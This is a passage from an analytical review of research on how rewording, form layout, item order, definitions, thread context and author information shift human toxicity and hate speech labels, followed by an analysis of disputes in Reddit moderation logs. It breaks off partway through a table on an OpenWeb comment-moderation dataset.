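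Researchers who build software to soften toxic text have produced thousands of pairs of original and softened texts, but they generally want to know whether the new version is milder. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024), five annotators ranked several softened versions of the same text by toxicity, which does not show whether a moderator would remove any of them. The pairs are also a selective sample. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) notes that some toxic texts have no non-toxic version with the same meaning, and it dropped the texts that its model could not rephrase. The remaining pairs probably underrepresent comments whose harm lay in the message rather than the wording.

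Masud, Bedi and colleagues (2022), in *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization*, did collect severity scores for both original and softened posts. The originals averaged 7.7 out of 10 for hate intensity, and 20 raters gave the versions softened by the researchers' system an average of 4.08. The drop was about 40% of the scale, compared with 7% in the HateBuffer experiment. However, the raters could see the original's score while judging the new version, and they knew that the aim was to reduce hatred. Some of the rewriting also changed the content substantially. In one pair the researchers prepared by hand, a joke about being unable to shoot women became one about being unable to speak to them.

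*Euphemistic Abuse* (Wiegand, Kampfmeier and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing what a moderator does when a euphemism appears without warning. The researchers gave crowd workers 97 plainly abusive sentences, such as "You are boring", and asked them to reword these without any abusive words. One worker wrote "You inspire me to fall asleep." Five other workers then labeled each new sentence without seeing the original, and the majority decided whether it was abusive.

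Sentences with nearly the same meaning sometimes received opposite labels. The workers judged "Your testosterone is showing" to be abusive but not "You have testosterone coming out your ears." Wiegand and colleagues suspected this happened because different people had labeled the two sentences. They gathered groups of similar sentences with conflicting labels and asked workers to label each group as a whole and pick out any sentence that did not belong. The relabeling changed about 7% of the labels in the final dataset.

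That 7% cannot serve as a human flip rate. Wiegand and colleagues reviewed only groups that already contained a conflict, and they did not measure how often the same workers would have changed their labels if shown identical sentences again. Asking for one label per group also encourages people to treat its members alike. Because nobody rated the 97 original sentences under the same instructions, the labels do not show how often people would have called the original insult abusive but accepted the more polite version.

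## Changing the question or the order while the text stays the same

The softening experiments changed the text, but raters may also change their labels when only the form they fill in is different. Survey researchers have long known that small changes to a question affect the answers. For example, people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, explain that people often have no settled opinion until someone asks. They then form one, partly from cues in the question, the answer options and whatever came before, and pick the option that fits best.

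A rater who has never considered whether "You are too stupid to vote" counts as hate speech is in the same position. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) is named for how the method of collecting labels affects the labels and the models trained on them.

### Two questions in five layouts

Kern and colleagues took 3,000 English-language tweets from an older dataset, choosing some that the original raters had agreed on and others that had split them. In late 2022 they recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific. Each person labeled up to 50 tweets, judging whether each one contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples first and could reopen the definitions at any time. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and three people labeled each tweet in each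 layout.

The overall rates in the table come from Kern and colleagues. The rates at the start of a batch come from *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a straight line to the same labels in the order raters saw the tweets.

| Layout | How raters answered | Offensive, overall | Hateful, overall | Hateful, start of batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One screen per tweet: tick hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | 51.6% | 26.8% | 27.7% |
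| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 30.4% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| D | All the tweets for hate speech, then all of them again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 34.2% |
| E | All the tweets for offensive language, then all of them again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 35.0% |

At the start of a batch, the estimated hate speech rate for the same tweets ranges from about 28% in layout A to 35% in layout E. Different people used each layout, but they were assigned at random, with about 180 per layout, so harsher raters are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

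Layout A produced the lowest overall rates for both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. One explanation for the low rates is what survey researchers call satisficing, or settling for a good enough answer. People told to tick everything that applies in a list tend to tick the first one or two reasonable options and barely look at the rest. A rater who ticked "hate speech", the first option, and moved on would have left "offensive language" blank. Kern and colleagues also suggest that people exaggerate the difference between two categories when they see them side by side. They could not separate these explanations, and they regret not running a sixth layout with the options reversed.

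The definitions may also have contributed. The tutorial included a tweet that supposedly contained both hate speech and offensive language, but the definition of offensive language covered only highly offensive language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech". Raters who saw both boxes together had more reason to think they should tick only one.

For hate speech, the bigger difference was between layouts where raters answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next (B and C) and layouts where they went through the whole batch once for each question (D and E). Perhaps raters feel less need to call a tweet hateful when they can call it offensive on the next screen. That explanation fits D better than E, because raters in E had already been able to call every tweet offensive.

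In an earlier experiment, Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, had 1,007 people label the same 20 tweets. Some answered the hate speech question first and saw the offensive-language question only if they said no. They called 46.6% of the tweets hateful, according to Kern and colleagues. Others answered the offensive-language question first and saw the hate speech question only if they said yes. They called 39.3% hateful. In this second version, raters could label a tweet hateful only if they had already called it offensive.

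Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels from different layouts using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. Alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. They did not repeat any layout with new raters, so the results don't separate the effect of the layout from the effect of using different people.

### From the first tweet to the fiftieth

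Beck and colleagues used the same labels to ask whether a tweet's place in the batch mattered. Because Kern and colleagues had put the tweets into batches at random and shuffled each batch, the share of hateful labels should have stayed roughly level from the first tweet to the fiftieth. Instead it fell slightly. The fitted line for hate speech has a slope of −0.00057 per position, and the line for offensive language has a slope of −0.00090. There are 49 steps from the first tweet to the fiftieth, so the falls are

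49 × 0.057 = 2.8 percentage points for hate speech

49 × 0.090 = 4.4 percentage points for offensive language

Beck and colleagues give the second figure as 4.5, which corresponds to 50 steps.

They think fatigue or boredom is the most likely cause. Other raters do seem to tire. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labeling sentiment gave longer runs of identical labels in later batches, where their agreement also fell. But fatigue can make raters careless without making them more lenient. Survey respondents who take shortcuts often say yes regardless of the question, and raters who did the same would have pushed the rates up. Fatigue should also have been worst on the second pass in layouts D and E. On that pass, the hate speech labels in E did fall faster than in any other layout, but the offensive-language labels in D fell the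 least.

Contrast is another possible explanation, since a very hateful tweet can make the next one look mild. Eckman and colleagues saw signs of this in their 20-tweet experiment, where raters called the same middling tweets hateful 51% of the time after less hateful ones and 33% of the time after more hateful ones. Similarly, one of the raters for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. In a shuffled batch, though, a late tweet is no more likely than an early one to follow a very hateful tweet, so contrast would produce a steady decline only if its effect built up over many abusive tweets.

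Raters may also have been learning what the tweets were like. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 workers scored the same five items, with all 120 possible orders covered across the group. The average scores for good and bad items were close together at the start and moved apart later, perhaps because people avoid extreme scores until they have seen the range. Raters who became better at telling hateful tweets from merely rude ones might label fewer tweets hateful, but they might equally label more, because they would notice hate they had missed before.

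Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test these explanations, because each batch had one fixed order. All 15 people who labeled a batch saw its fiftieth tweet after the same 49 tweets. To test for fatigue, researchers would have to show that tweet early to some raters and late to others. To test for contrast, they would have to show it after different tweets, and to test for learning, they would need to know whether the later labels were more accurate.

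It also weakens the evidence that position matters at all. The standard errors that Beck and colleagues report, 0.00015 and 0.00016, are what one gets by treating all 44,550 labels as independent. But the 15 labels for a tweet share its content as well as its position. If slightly more of the nasty tweets happened to land near the start of their batches, the line would slope downward even if position affected nobody. The usual correction is to multiply the standard error by

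√(1 + 14ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between tweets. The agreement between layouts suggests that ρ is roughly 0.3 for hate speech and 0.45 for offensive language. The hate speech estimate then becomes a fall of 2.8 points, give or take about 3.3, and the offensive-language estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. Beck and colleagues checked that the slopes survived adjustments for rater, layout and batch, but none of these takes account of what the tweets said. The comparison between layouts is on firmer ground, because all five used the same tweets in the same order.

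There is better evidence that order can bias a gold label. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) examined quality scores for machine translations. Workers scored a translation lower after a poor one than after a good one, with a gap of 0.18 standard deviations of a worker's scores. Averaging over 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. This effect is the opposite of contrast, which would raise a translation's score after a poor one. In two tasks with yes-or-no labels, however, Mathur and colleagues found that careful workers were less likely to repeat the label they had just given. The direction of the bias in a new task is therefore hard to predict, but giving each rater a separate random order turns the bias into noise that averages out.

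### Describing a comment and enforcing a rule

The tweet experiment used the same definitions throughout. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, varied the definition. They took 1,000 texts from existing datasets of tweets, Facebook posts and Wikipedia comments, and had crowd workers relabel them as toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, or any of the four. The instructions used the same examples each time and changed only the term and its definition.

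Agreement was low and varied from one batch of 200 texts to the next. It varied least for toxicity and the catch-all category, but even for those two Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.5. Workers agreed more consistently on texts from a hate speech dataset when they judged them for toxicity than when they judged them for hate speech. Some of the variation between batches may come from the workers, since Korre and colleagues did not necessarily have the same people label each batch.

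A changed definition can justify a changed label, but Korre and colleagues also found disagreement under a single definition. Their definition of abusive language explicitly included profanity, but workers disagreed about texts containing plain profanity. Some may have been relying on their own idea of abuse. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter report that survey respondents tend to skip instructions and definitions, especially when they think they already know the concept. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) cites earlier studies in which giving people a definition of hate speech did not improve agreement, and in which more detailed guidelines changed people's labels without necessarily making them better.

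Raters also answer differently when a yes means someone has broken a rule. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented a forum rule that prohibited comments with any of three features. One group of raters said which features each comment had, without seeing the rule. Another group read the rule and said whether each comment broke it. Each group labeled each of 2,000 comments 20 times.

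The two sets of answers should have matched, because any one feature was enough to break the rule. But the raters who saw the rule found fewer violations. The average difference was under 8 percentage points, and it was larger in similar tests with photographs of meals and dogs. Telling the other raters that the purpose was to judge whether comments were respectful did not remove the difference. Across all the tests, people who saw the rule were less likely to report 11 of the 12 features, so they apparently judged the facts more leniently as well.

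This looks like a small general shift toward leniency. Only 3.5% of the individual comments got significantly different labels from the two groups, which is no more than chance could produce at the 5% significance level. However, with only 20 labels per group, the test could detect only large differences. If the shift carries over to real platforms, raters who only describe comments will be somewhat harsher than moderators who enforce rules on them.

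### What a classifier learns from the form

Kern and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the labels from each layout to find out whether a layout's effect on labels carried over to models. They used BERT, an older and fairly small language model, with 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, and repeated the training ten times. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's accuracy on harmful tweets and on harmless ones. Against test labels pooled from all five layouts, balanced accuracy ranged from 77.2% (layout A) to 80.2% (layout C) for offensive language, and from 68.1% (C) to 70.4% (B) for hate speech.

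Those gaps are small, but the classifiers differed more in which tweets they flagged as offensive. Classifiers trained on layouts B to E made very similar predictions, with an alpha of 0.86 to 0.90 between them. The classifier trained on layout A agreed with the others much less, at 0.68 to 0.75. The majority labels that people gave in layouts B to E had agreed at only 0.70 to 0.74, so training seems to have averaged out much of the raters' random inconsistency while preserving whatever was different about layout A. The hate speech classifiers' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, and no single layout stood out.

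Kern and colleagues did not find that classifiers scored best against test labels from the layout they were trained on, which counts against a strong effect of layout on training. The layout used to collect the *test* labels often mattered more. The offensive-language classifiers scored worse against labels from layout D than against labels from layout E, whichever layout they had trained on. Korre and colleagues found a much larger effect of this kind when the definition changed. They trained a classifier on the original labels for Wikipedia comments and scored it on other comments from the same dataset. Its accuracy was 85% against the new toxicity labels and 61% against the new hate speech labels, although its predictions were identical. Part of the gap reflects a real difference between the definitions, because a comment can be rude without attacking a group.

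Balagopalan and colleagues found that models trained on the descriptive labels reported more rule violations than people did when they judged violations directly. They suspect that developers routinely train systems this way, and they give Perspective API as one example.

Nobody seems to have repeated the five-layout experiment with new raters. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalyzed the original human labels and found a standard deviation across layouts of 2.7 percentage points for hate speech and 3.3 for offensive language, less than the variation they found when they changed the task design for language models. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why people label offensive and hateful language differently, lists the labeling setup and the order of items among the influences it does not account for. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends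 collecting repeated judgments and having the same raters label overlapping sets of items, which would help researchers separate these influences from real differences of opinion.

Part of what a monitor learns from labels like these therefore comes from the form that raters filled in. Raters called 33.5% of the tweets hateful in layout D and 26.8% in layout A. A monitor that reproduced the layout D labels perfectly would be wrong on at least 6.7% of the same tweets when scored against the layout A labels, even though both layouts used the same definition of hate speech. Adding more raters would not close the gap if they all used the same form. Kern and colleagues suggest collecting labels with a mix of layouts, which would make the labels depend less on any one form. The labels would not necessarily be more correct, because the study did not find that any layout was clearly better than the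 rest.

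## Showing raters the conversation around a comment

Raters may learn a lot about a comment from the rest of the conversation, whereas a new layout or order gives them no new information about it. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the comment "Keep the hell out", written in reply to someone who had asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". A moderator who saw only the reply would probably call it toxic.

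Most toxicity datasets come from raters who saw each comment alone. Several research groups have had people label comments both with and without context, and their results differ even on whether context makes comments seem more toxic or less.

### Changes that cancel out

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) used 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to one another. One group of crowd workers saw only the comment. Another group also saw the discussion's title and the parent comment (the one it replied to). Three people in each group labeled each comment, and nobody belonged to both groups.

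The group without context called 11 comments toxic (4.4%), and the group with context called 16 toxic (6.4%). The net rise was 2 percentage points, but the label changed on 13 comments (5.2%), because nine (3.6%) became toxic in context and four (1.6%) stopped being toxic. One of the comments that context cleared was a question about "flaming gays", which referred to a flame drawn on a gay pride emblem. Context can also make a comment look worse. "Nope, I don't think so" seems harmless until the reader sees that it answers "might it be that I am sincere?"

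As with softened wording, opposite changes can cancel out in an average. Raters might call 10 of 100 comments toxic, then read the threads, clear 4 of the 10 as banter between friends, and flag 4 of the other 90 as sarcastic attacks. The toxic share would stay at 10% although 8 labels had changed.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Jewish people. A language model then wrote a harmful and a benign conversation around each post, and people rated the 4,302 versions that passed a quality check. The share labelled toxic was 40.0% both with and without the conversations. But context shifted labels toward toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and toward harmless for posts about the other five groups. The researchers chose the mix of harmful and benign conversations,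 so the unchanged overall share is weak evidence about real threads.

The 5.2% figure leaves some doubt about whether context makes raters more likely to call Wikipedia comments toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a significant increase, but if context were equally likely to change a label in either direction, 13 changes would split nine to four or more unevenly about 27% of the time. Their larger dataset is better evidence of an increase. Raters called 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context and 1.5% of 10,000 other comments toxic with it. Because the comments were different, this comparison can't show how many labels context would have changed.

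### The same ten people, with and without the thread

Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, used the same group of raters with and without the surrounding conversation. Ten master's students, each of whom had already labeled about 52,000 comments, rated 10,759 comments from 100 threads under YouTube videos about COVID-19. They labeled each comment as acceptable, inappropriate (meaning vulgar or obscene), offensive or violent. In the first round they read whole threads. Two weeks later they labeled the comments in isolation and in random order. Two students labeled each comment in each round, and nobody received the same comment twice.

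The students agreed with one another slightly more when they could see the thread. Krippendorff's alpha rose by an average of 0.035, with increases for eight of the ten students. The gain was largest for replies. For comments that opened a thread, alpha rose for seven of the ten students, and the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.084).

Some of this gain may have come from the order of the comments. In the first round, both students who labeled a comment had just read the same earlier comments. Mathur and colleagues found that raters who work through items in the same order share the biases that order creates, which would raise agreement without making the labels better.

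Context also made the students harsher. They chose "acceptable" 2.5 percentage points less often when they saw the thread, and the largest relative difference was in the violent category. Ljubešić and colleagues paired the labels for each comment across the two rounds. In 62 pairs, the comment was labeled violent in context and acceptable alone, and in 23 it was the reverse. Both students who saw "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" alone found it acceptable. The two who saw it in context knew that the video showed the US president meeting members of Congress, and they called it violent. Context had the opposite effect on a comment recommending disinfectant as a drink. A student who saw it alone took it for incitement to self-harm, while those who saw it in context recognized the sarcasm.

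Ljubešić and colleagues observe that the most extreme differences usually came from the video's topic or the tone of the whole thread, and much less from the nearest replies. Raters who see only the parent comment would miss that information.

### From 7.2% to 1.2% in news comments

Xenos and colleagues took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public archive of comments on news sites, and had five new raters judge each one alongside its parent comment. The original raters had seen each comment alone. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. In one case, 70% of the original raters found an accusation of "innate bigotry and racism" toxic. None of the new raters did, since they could see that it was a reply to a complaint about foreigners coming to ruin the environment.

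*"You" Is Not Toxic* counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. By that standard, the original raters called 7.2% of the replies toxic, and the raters who saw the parent comment called 1.2% toxic.

The parent comment probably doesn't explain all of this sixfold drop. Xenos and colleagues hired the new raters through a different platform, in seven English-speaking countries, and selected them for high accuracy. The number of raters may matter too. Xenos and colleagues put the original number at ten per comment, but according to *"You" Is Not Toxic*, two thirds of the comments in its much larger sample from the archive had four. "At least half" means two raters out of four but three out of five. If each rater has a 30% chance of calling a certain comment toxic, the chance that the comment counts as toxic is

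with four raters: 1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 35%

with five raters: 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 16%

The chance falls by more than half, although nobody has changed their mind. The choice of cut-off clearly has some effect. If both analyses had used the same cut-off on the same comments, the net fall from 7.2% to 1.2% would have required at least 6% of the labels to change, but Xenos and colleagues' own yes-or-no labels changed for only 5.3% of comments.

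### Why the estimates differ

*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) also found a large fall, and its raters were better matched because they came from the same pool of crowd workers both times. They labelled 8,018 tweets with the earlier part of the thread and, about three months later, without it.

| Study | Comments | Context | Raters | Harmful when seen alone | Harmful in context |
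|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 from Wikipedia | Parent comment and title | Two separate groups | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Ljubešić and colleagues | 10,759 from YouTube | Whole thread | Same ten people | | 2.5 points higher |
| Xenos and colleagues | 9,903 news replies | Parent comment | Original raters, then new ones | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | All earlier tweets in the thread | Same pool of workers | 18% | 10% |

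Researchers have sometimes confused the direction of the effect. Xenos and colleagues found a fall but describe it as consistent with the Wikipedia study, which found a rise. Ljubešić and colleagues cite both studies as finding a rise.

Base rates could explain some of the conflict. Without context, raters judged only 11 of the Wikipedia comments toxic and the other 239 non-toxic. With context, 4 of the 11 (36%) changed to non-toxic and 9 of the 239 (4%) changed to toxic, so the total rose. If the same rates applied to Menini and colleagues' tweets, of which 18% seemed abusive alone, about 6.5% of all the tweets would change to non-abusive and about 3% to abusive, so the total would fall. The 36% is a very rough estimate because it comes from only 11 comments, but the example shows that context can have the same effect on each type of comment and still raise the total in one study and lower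 it in another.

Another difference between the comments is that friends often swear at each other on Twitter, probably more than Wikipedia's editors do. Menini and colleagues measured how closely the "abusive" label tracked the presence of a swearword, using a coefficient that works like a correlation. It was 0.77 when workers saw the tweet alone and 0.39 when they saw the thread. A rater who sees only the tweet may treat a swearword as the best available evidence of abuse, but the thread can show that two people are joking.

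Menini and colleagues also report that workers who saw the context judged 12% of tweets abusive when there was one earlier tweet and 6% when there were six or more. But workers who saw no context also judged fewer of the tweets from longer threads abusive (14%, against 20%). Showing the context lowered the share by about 8 points in both cases, so these figures are weak evidence that more context has a larger effect.

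The raters also answered different questions. The Wikipedia study used much the same definition of toxicity as Perspective API, while Ljubešić and colleagues had a separate label for vulgarity. Context can show that an insult is a harmless joke between friends, but it doesn't make a vulgar word less vulgar.

All of these studies also lack a baseline, because nobody labeled the comments twice under the same conditions. In the larger Wikipedia dataset, alpha was about 0.7. If 5% of comments are toxic, two raters with that level of agreement will disagree on

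(1 − 0.7) × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.9%

of comments even when both see the same thing. Majority votes are steadier than individual labels, but some of the 5.2% is probably ordinary disagreement that has nothing to do with context.

### Telling raters about the author

Readers on a platform can often see an author's name, picture and earlier posts, while raters usually see only the text. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) tested whether information about the author would change how people rated tweets in African American English. Separate groups of workers rated a sample of 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw which dialect a statistical model had inferred from the tweet's words, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race.

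| Ratings of tweets in African American English | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", it could offend someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Yes", it offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to think a tweet could offend someone, but only the instructions about race significantly changed whether they found it offensive themselves.

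*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) takes this as evidence that part of the problem lies in the annotation, not the tweets. That is plausible, since a rater who doesn't know the dialect could easily mistake a friendly greeting for an insult. But Sap and colleagues point out that three quarters of their workers were White, and that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that this kind of prompting can also reinforce raters' biases. Without an independent standard for which tweets were offensive, it is hard to say how much of the change was a correction.

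When a group has reclaimed a slur, raters' judgments of a post that uses it can depend on the author's identity. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) built a dataset by inserting different slurs into each of 109 posts by non-binary Twitter users. Six transgender and non-binary raters judged 15.5% of the results harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% harmful if not. Much of this gap follows from the definition of harm that the raters received, which counted most of the listed offenses only if someone outside the targeted group committed them.

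Telling raters about the author doesn't necessarily make them agree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 people from communities that have reclaimed slurs to judge 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. They said whether an automated moderator should report each post as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author was an outsider. Their answers shifted with the assumed author, but alpha was never above 0.25 in either case. Two people read the same post about "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because only one of them thought of Beyoncé. The samples were small, and the differences between types of post were not statistically significant.

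### Holding context fixed in a consistency test

A person or monitor can be right to change a decision after learning something that matters under the rule. For example, a rater who clears "Keep the hell out" after reading the question about the film has corrected a mistake. The label would also flip if the rater cleared the comment because it came fiftieth in the batch instead of first, even though the rater had learned nothing about the comment. A test of consistency under rewording therefore has to change only the words and keep the thread and the information about the author the same.

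As with rewordings, what is relevant depends on the rule. Under Dorn and colleagues' definition, a verdict on a slur should often change with the author, but that change would be an error under a rule that banned the slur whoever used it. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) goes further and argues that context is part of toxicity itself, so toxicity is not a fixed property of a text. On that view, the same sentence in two threads is two different items, and a monitor has no reason to give them the same label.

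*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that context also significantly changed people's judgments of whether a request to an AI system is safe to answer. The Stanford AIMS Lab's page for the benchmark lists 450 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 raters per item. A guard model that ignored context would give the same verdict on a request in both contexts. It would look perfectly stable, but whenever the human verdict changed, the model would be wrong in one of the two contexts.

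The gold labels need to come from raters who had the same information as the monitor. A monitor that exactly reproduced the original labels for the news replies would flag 7.2% of them. Judged by the labels from raters who saw the parent comment, it could be right to flag at most 1.2% of the replies, so at least five of every six flags would count as false alarms. Annotators for *ToxiREX* saw each comment much as it would have appeared on Reddit, so a monitor scored on their labels would need the thread too. However, language models don't necessarily use a parent comment the way people do.

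Context also affects which rewordings preserve the meaning. Without the thread, "Stay the hell away" is a close paraphrase of "Keep the hell out". As an answer to the question about the film, the reworded reply no longer gives the title and might well be an insult. Researchers who reword replies therefore need to check each new version against the thread, or they may count a justified change of verdict as an inconsistency.

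## Disagreement among working moderators

The decisions in these experiments had no effect on real comments. When a working moderator removes something, the author may object and a colleague may put it back. Some communities on Reddit publish their moderation logs, so outsiders can see when one moderator undoes another's decision.

### Five years of Reddit logs

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 communities, most of them about politics or other contentious subjects. They excluded logs from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in case moderators had begun to use language models. In these logs, 783 people and 67 bots made 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove about 3.7 million comments. People made 56% of the decisions.

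A comment counts as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on it. Disputed comments account for 13.54% of the actions, which Alipour and colleagues describe as one case in seven. The share of comments that are disputed must be smaller, because every dispute involves at least two actions. The 578,251 actions in disputes cover at most about 289,000 comments, which is 7.8% of the total, or one in 13.

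In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person acted last. In 93% of those, a person approved the comment straight after the bot removed it. Many of the bots only search for keywords. One removed a joke by a self-described "europoor" because that word was in the community's racism filter. Another removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren".

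Alipour and colleagues call this pattern overmoderation, but some of it may be deliberate. In one community, a bot posted a notice that the moderators were filtering every comment as spam by default. A person who then approves a harmless comment isn't really disagreeing with anyone, since nobody had judged it harmful.

The figures for disputes among people do not fit together. Alipour and colleagues write that 53.86% of disputes involve only human moderators, but also that just 7.79% began and ended with a person. If both were true, the disputes involving only people would have averaged at least 27 actions each, which is hard to believe. More likely, 53.86% is the share of the *actions* in disputes that people took. If every dispute consisted of one first action and one last action, the sequences would put that share at

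(87.00 + 0.73 + 2 × 7.79) / 200 ≈ 51.7%

where 0.73 is the percentage of disputes that began with a person and ended with a bot. A few extra actions by people would make up the difference. On this reading, bots had a part in more than nine disputes in ten, and not in "almost half", as the paper's abstract has it. Disputes that began and ended with a person would then affect at most 0.6% of the comments in the logs.

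### Disputed rules and senior moderators

Only about 594,000 of the comments had a usable reason for the decision. Among these, trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed comments and 5% of the undisputed ones. Also more common in disputes were hate speech (9% of disputed comments), harassment (7%) and brigading, in which users of one community join another's discussions to sway them (8%). Formatting rules accounted for 11% of undisputed comments and led to few disputes.

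It makes sense that moderators would disagree more about trolling, which depends on the author's intent, than about a limit on title length. But bots started most of the disputes, so the percentages partly reflect which keyword filters worked badly and are weaker evidence about which rules people interpret differently.

Alipour and colleagues examined 11,587 pairs of opposing actions and found that moderators who reversed another's decision had served 51 days longer on average than the person they reversed, with a 95% interval of 37 to 65 days. They interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. The gap is small for communities where some moderators had served for years. Part of it may be the time between the two decisions, because the researchers measured experience at the moment of each action. The gap also doesn't show who was right, since senior moderators may feel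 freer to overrule others.

### Language models on disputed comments

Alipour and colleagues drew 1,000 comments from each community to test language models. Half were disputed, and each half contained equal numbers of comments that had ended up approved and removed. Six models received each comment with its community's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove it. The researchers treated the last action in the log as the correct answer.

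The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for removals and the F1 for approvals. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of a model's removals (or approvals) that were correct. A coin toss would score about 0.5.

| Comments | Llama 70B | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, people only | 0.61 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, at least one bot | 0.59 | 0.56–0.60 |
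| Disputed, people only | 0.51 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot | 0.51 | 0.38–0.51 |

The models did no better than a coin toss on disputes between human moderators, and several did worse. This shows that the outcome of these disputes is hard to predict from the text. Alipour and colleagues go further than this evidence supports, concluding that the comments are inherently harder to judge and so better models may not help much. One comment in this group began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and was eventually removed. A classifier that the researchers had trained on other comments from the logs gave removal only about a 9% chance. Nothing in the words suggests a violation, so the reason probably lay in the thread, the commenter's history or a decision to clear the whole discussion, none of which the models saw.

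The six models scored just as poorly on undisputed bot decisions, which also suggests that disagreement among moderators alone does not explain their poor scores. All six were small or mid-sized, and much stronger models now exist.

### A dispute requires a second look

A dispute enters the log only if someone looks at a comment again and acts on it. Suppose moderators remove 1,000 comments, and a colleague checks 100 of the removals and reverses 30. The log would contain disputes over 3% of the comments, although the colleague disagreed with 30% of the decisions they checked. If they had checked all 1,000, they could have reversed anywhere from 30 to 930. The total would probably be well below 300, because people tend to check decisions that look doubtful, but no one could tell from the log how far below.

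In political communities, bots with keyword filters removed comments for containing words like "idiot", including one whose author was calling themselves an idiot. People rarely reversed these removals. Alipour and colleagues see this as a difference in moderation culture, but it could also mean that nobody checked the removals.

Even when a second moderator reviews a removed comment, the review isn't independent, because the moderator knows that someone removed it and may be inclined to defer to that colleague or glad to overrule them. If a single moderator removes a comment and later restores it, the log records both actions, but Alipour and colleagues class the comment as undisputed. Their dispute figures therefore don't measure how often moderators reverse their own decisions, whereas raters in the relabeling experiments changed a quarter of their labels.

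The log can't show how rewording affects decisions either. Each comment appears in only one wording, and two similar comments will usually also differ in thread, author and moderator. A community could measure disagreement by sending a random sample of comments to a second moderator who doesn't know the first decision. To measure the effect of wording, it could add both reworded and exact copies of comments to the queue and compare the decisions.

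### Users, software and professionals on ten comments

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) uses a dataset from OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news publishers. Everyone judged the same ten comments, whether or not anyone had objected to them. The comments were real ones from AOL, two for each of five kinds of incivility. OpenWeb's AI system had either published each comment subject to a later check or held it for approval, and one professional moderator had then approved or blocked it. In a later survey, 863 registered users said whether each comment should stay up, giving 8,588 decisions.

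The agreement rates in this table follow from the figures that Barnoy reports for the individual comments.

| Category | Users who would leave each comment up | Users agreeing with the AI | Users agreeing with professionals | AI and professionals agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 82%, 51% | 66% | 66% | 2 of 2 |
| Personal attacks | 83%, 56% | 63% | 63% | 2 of 2 |
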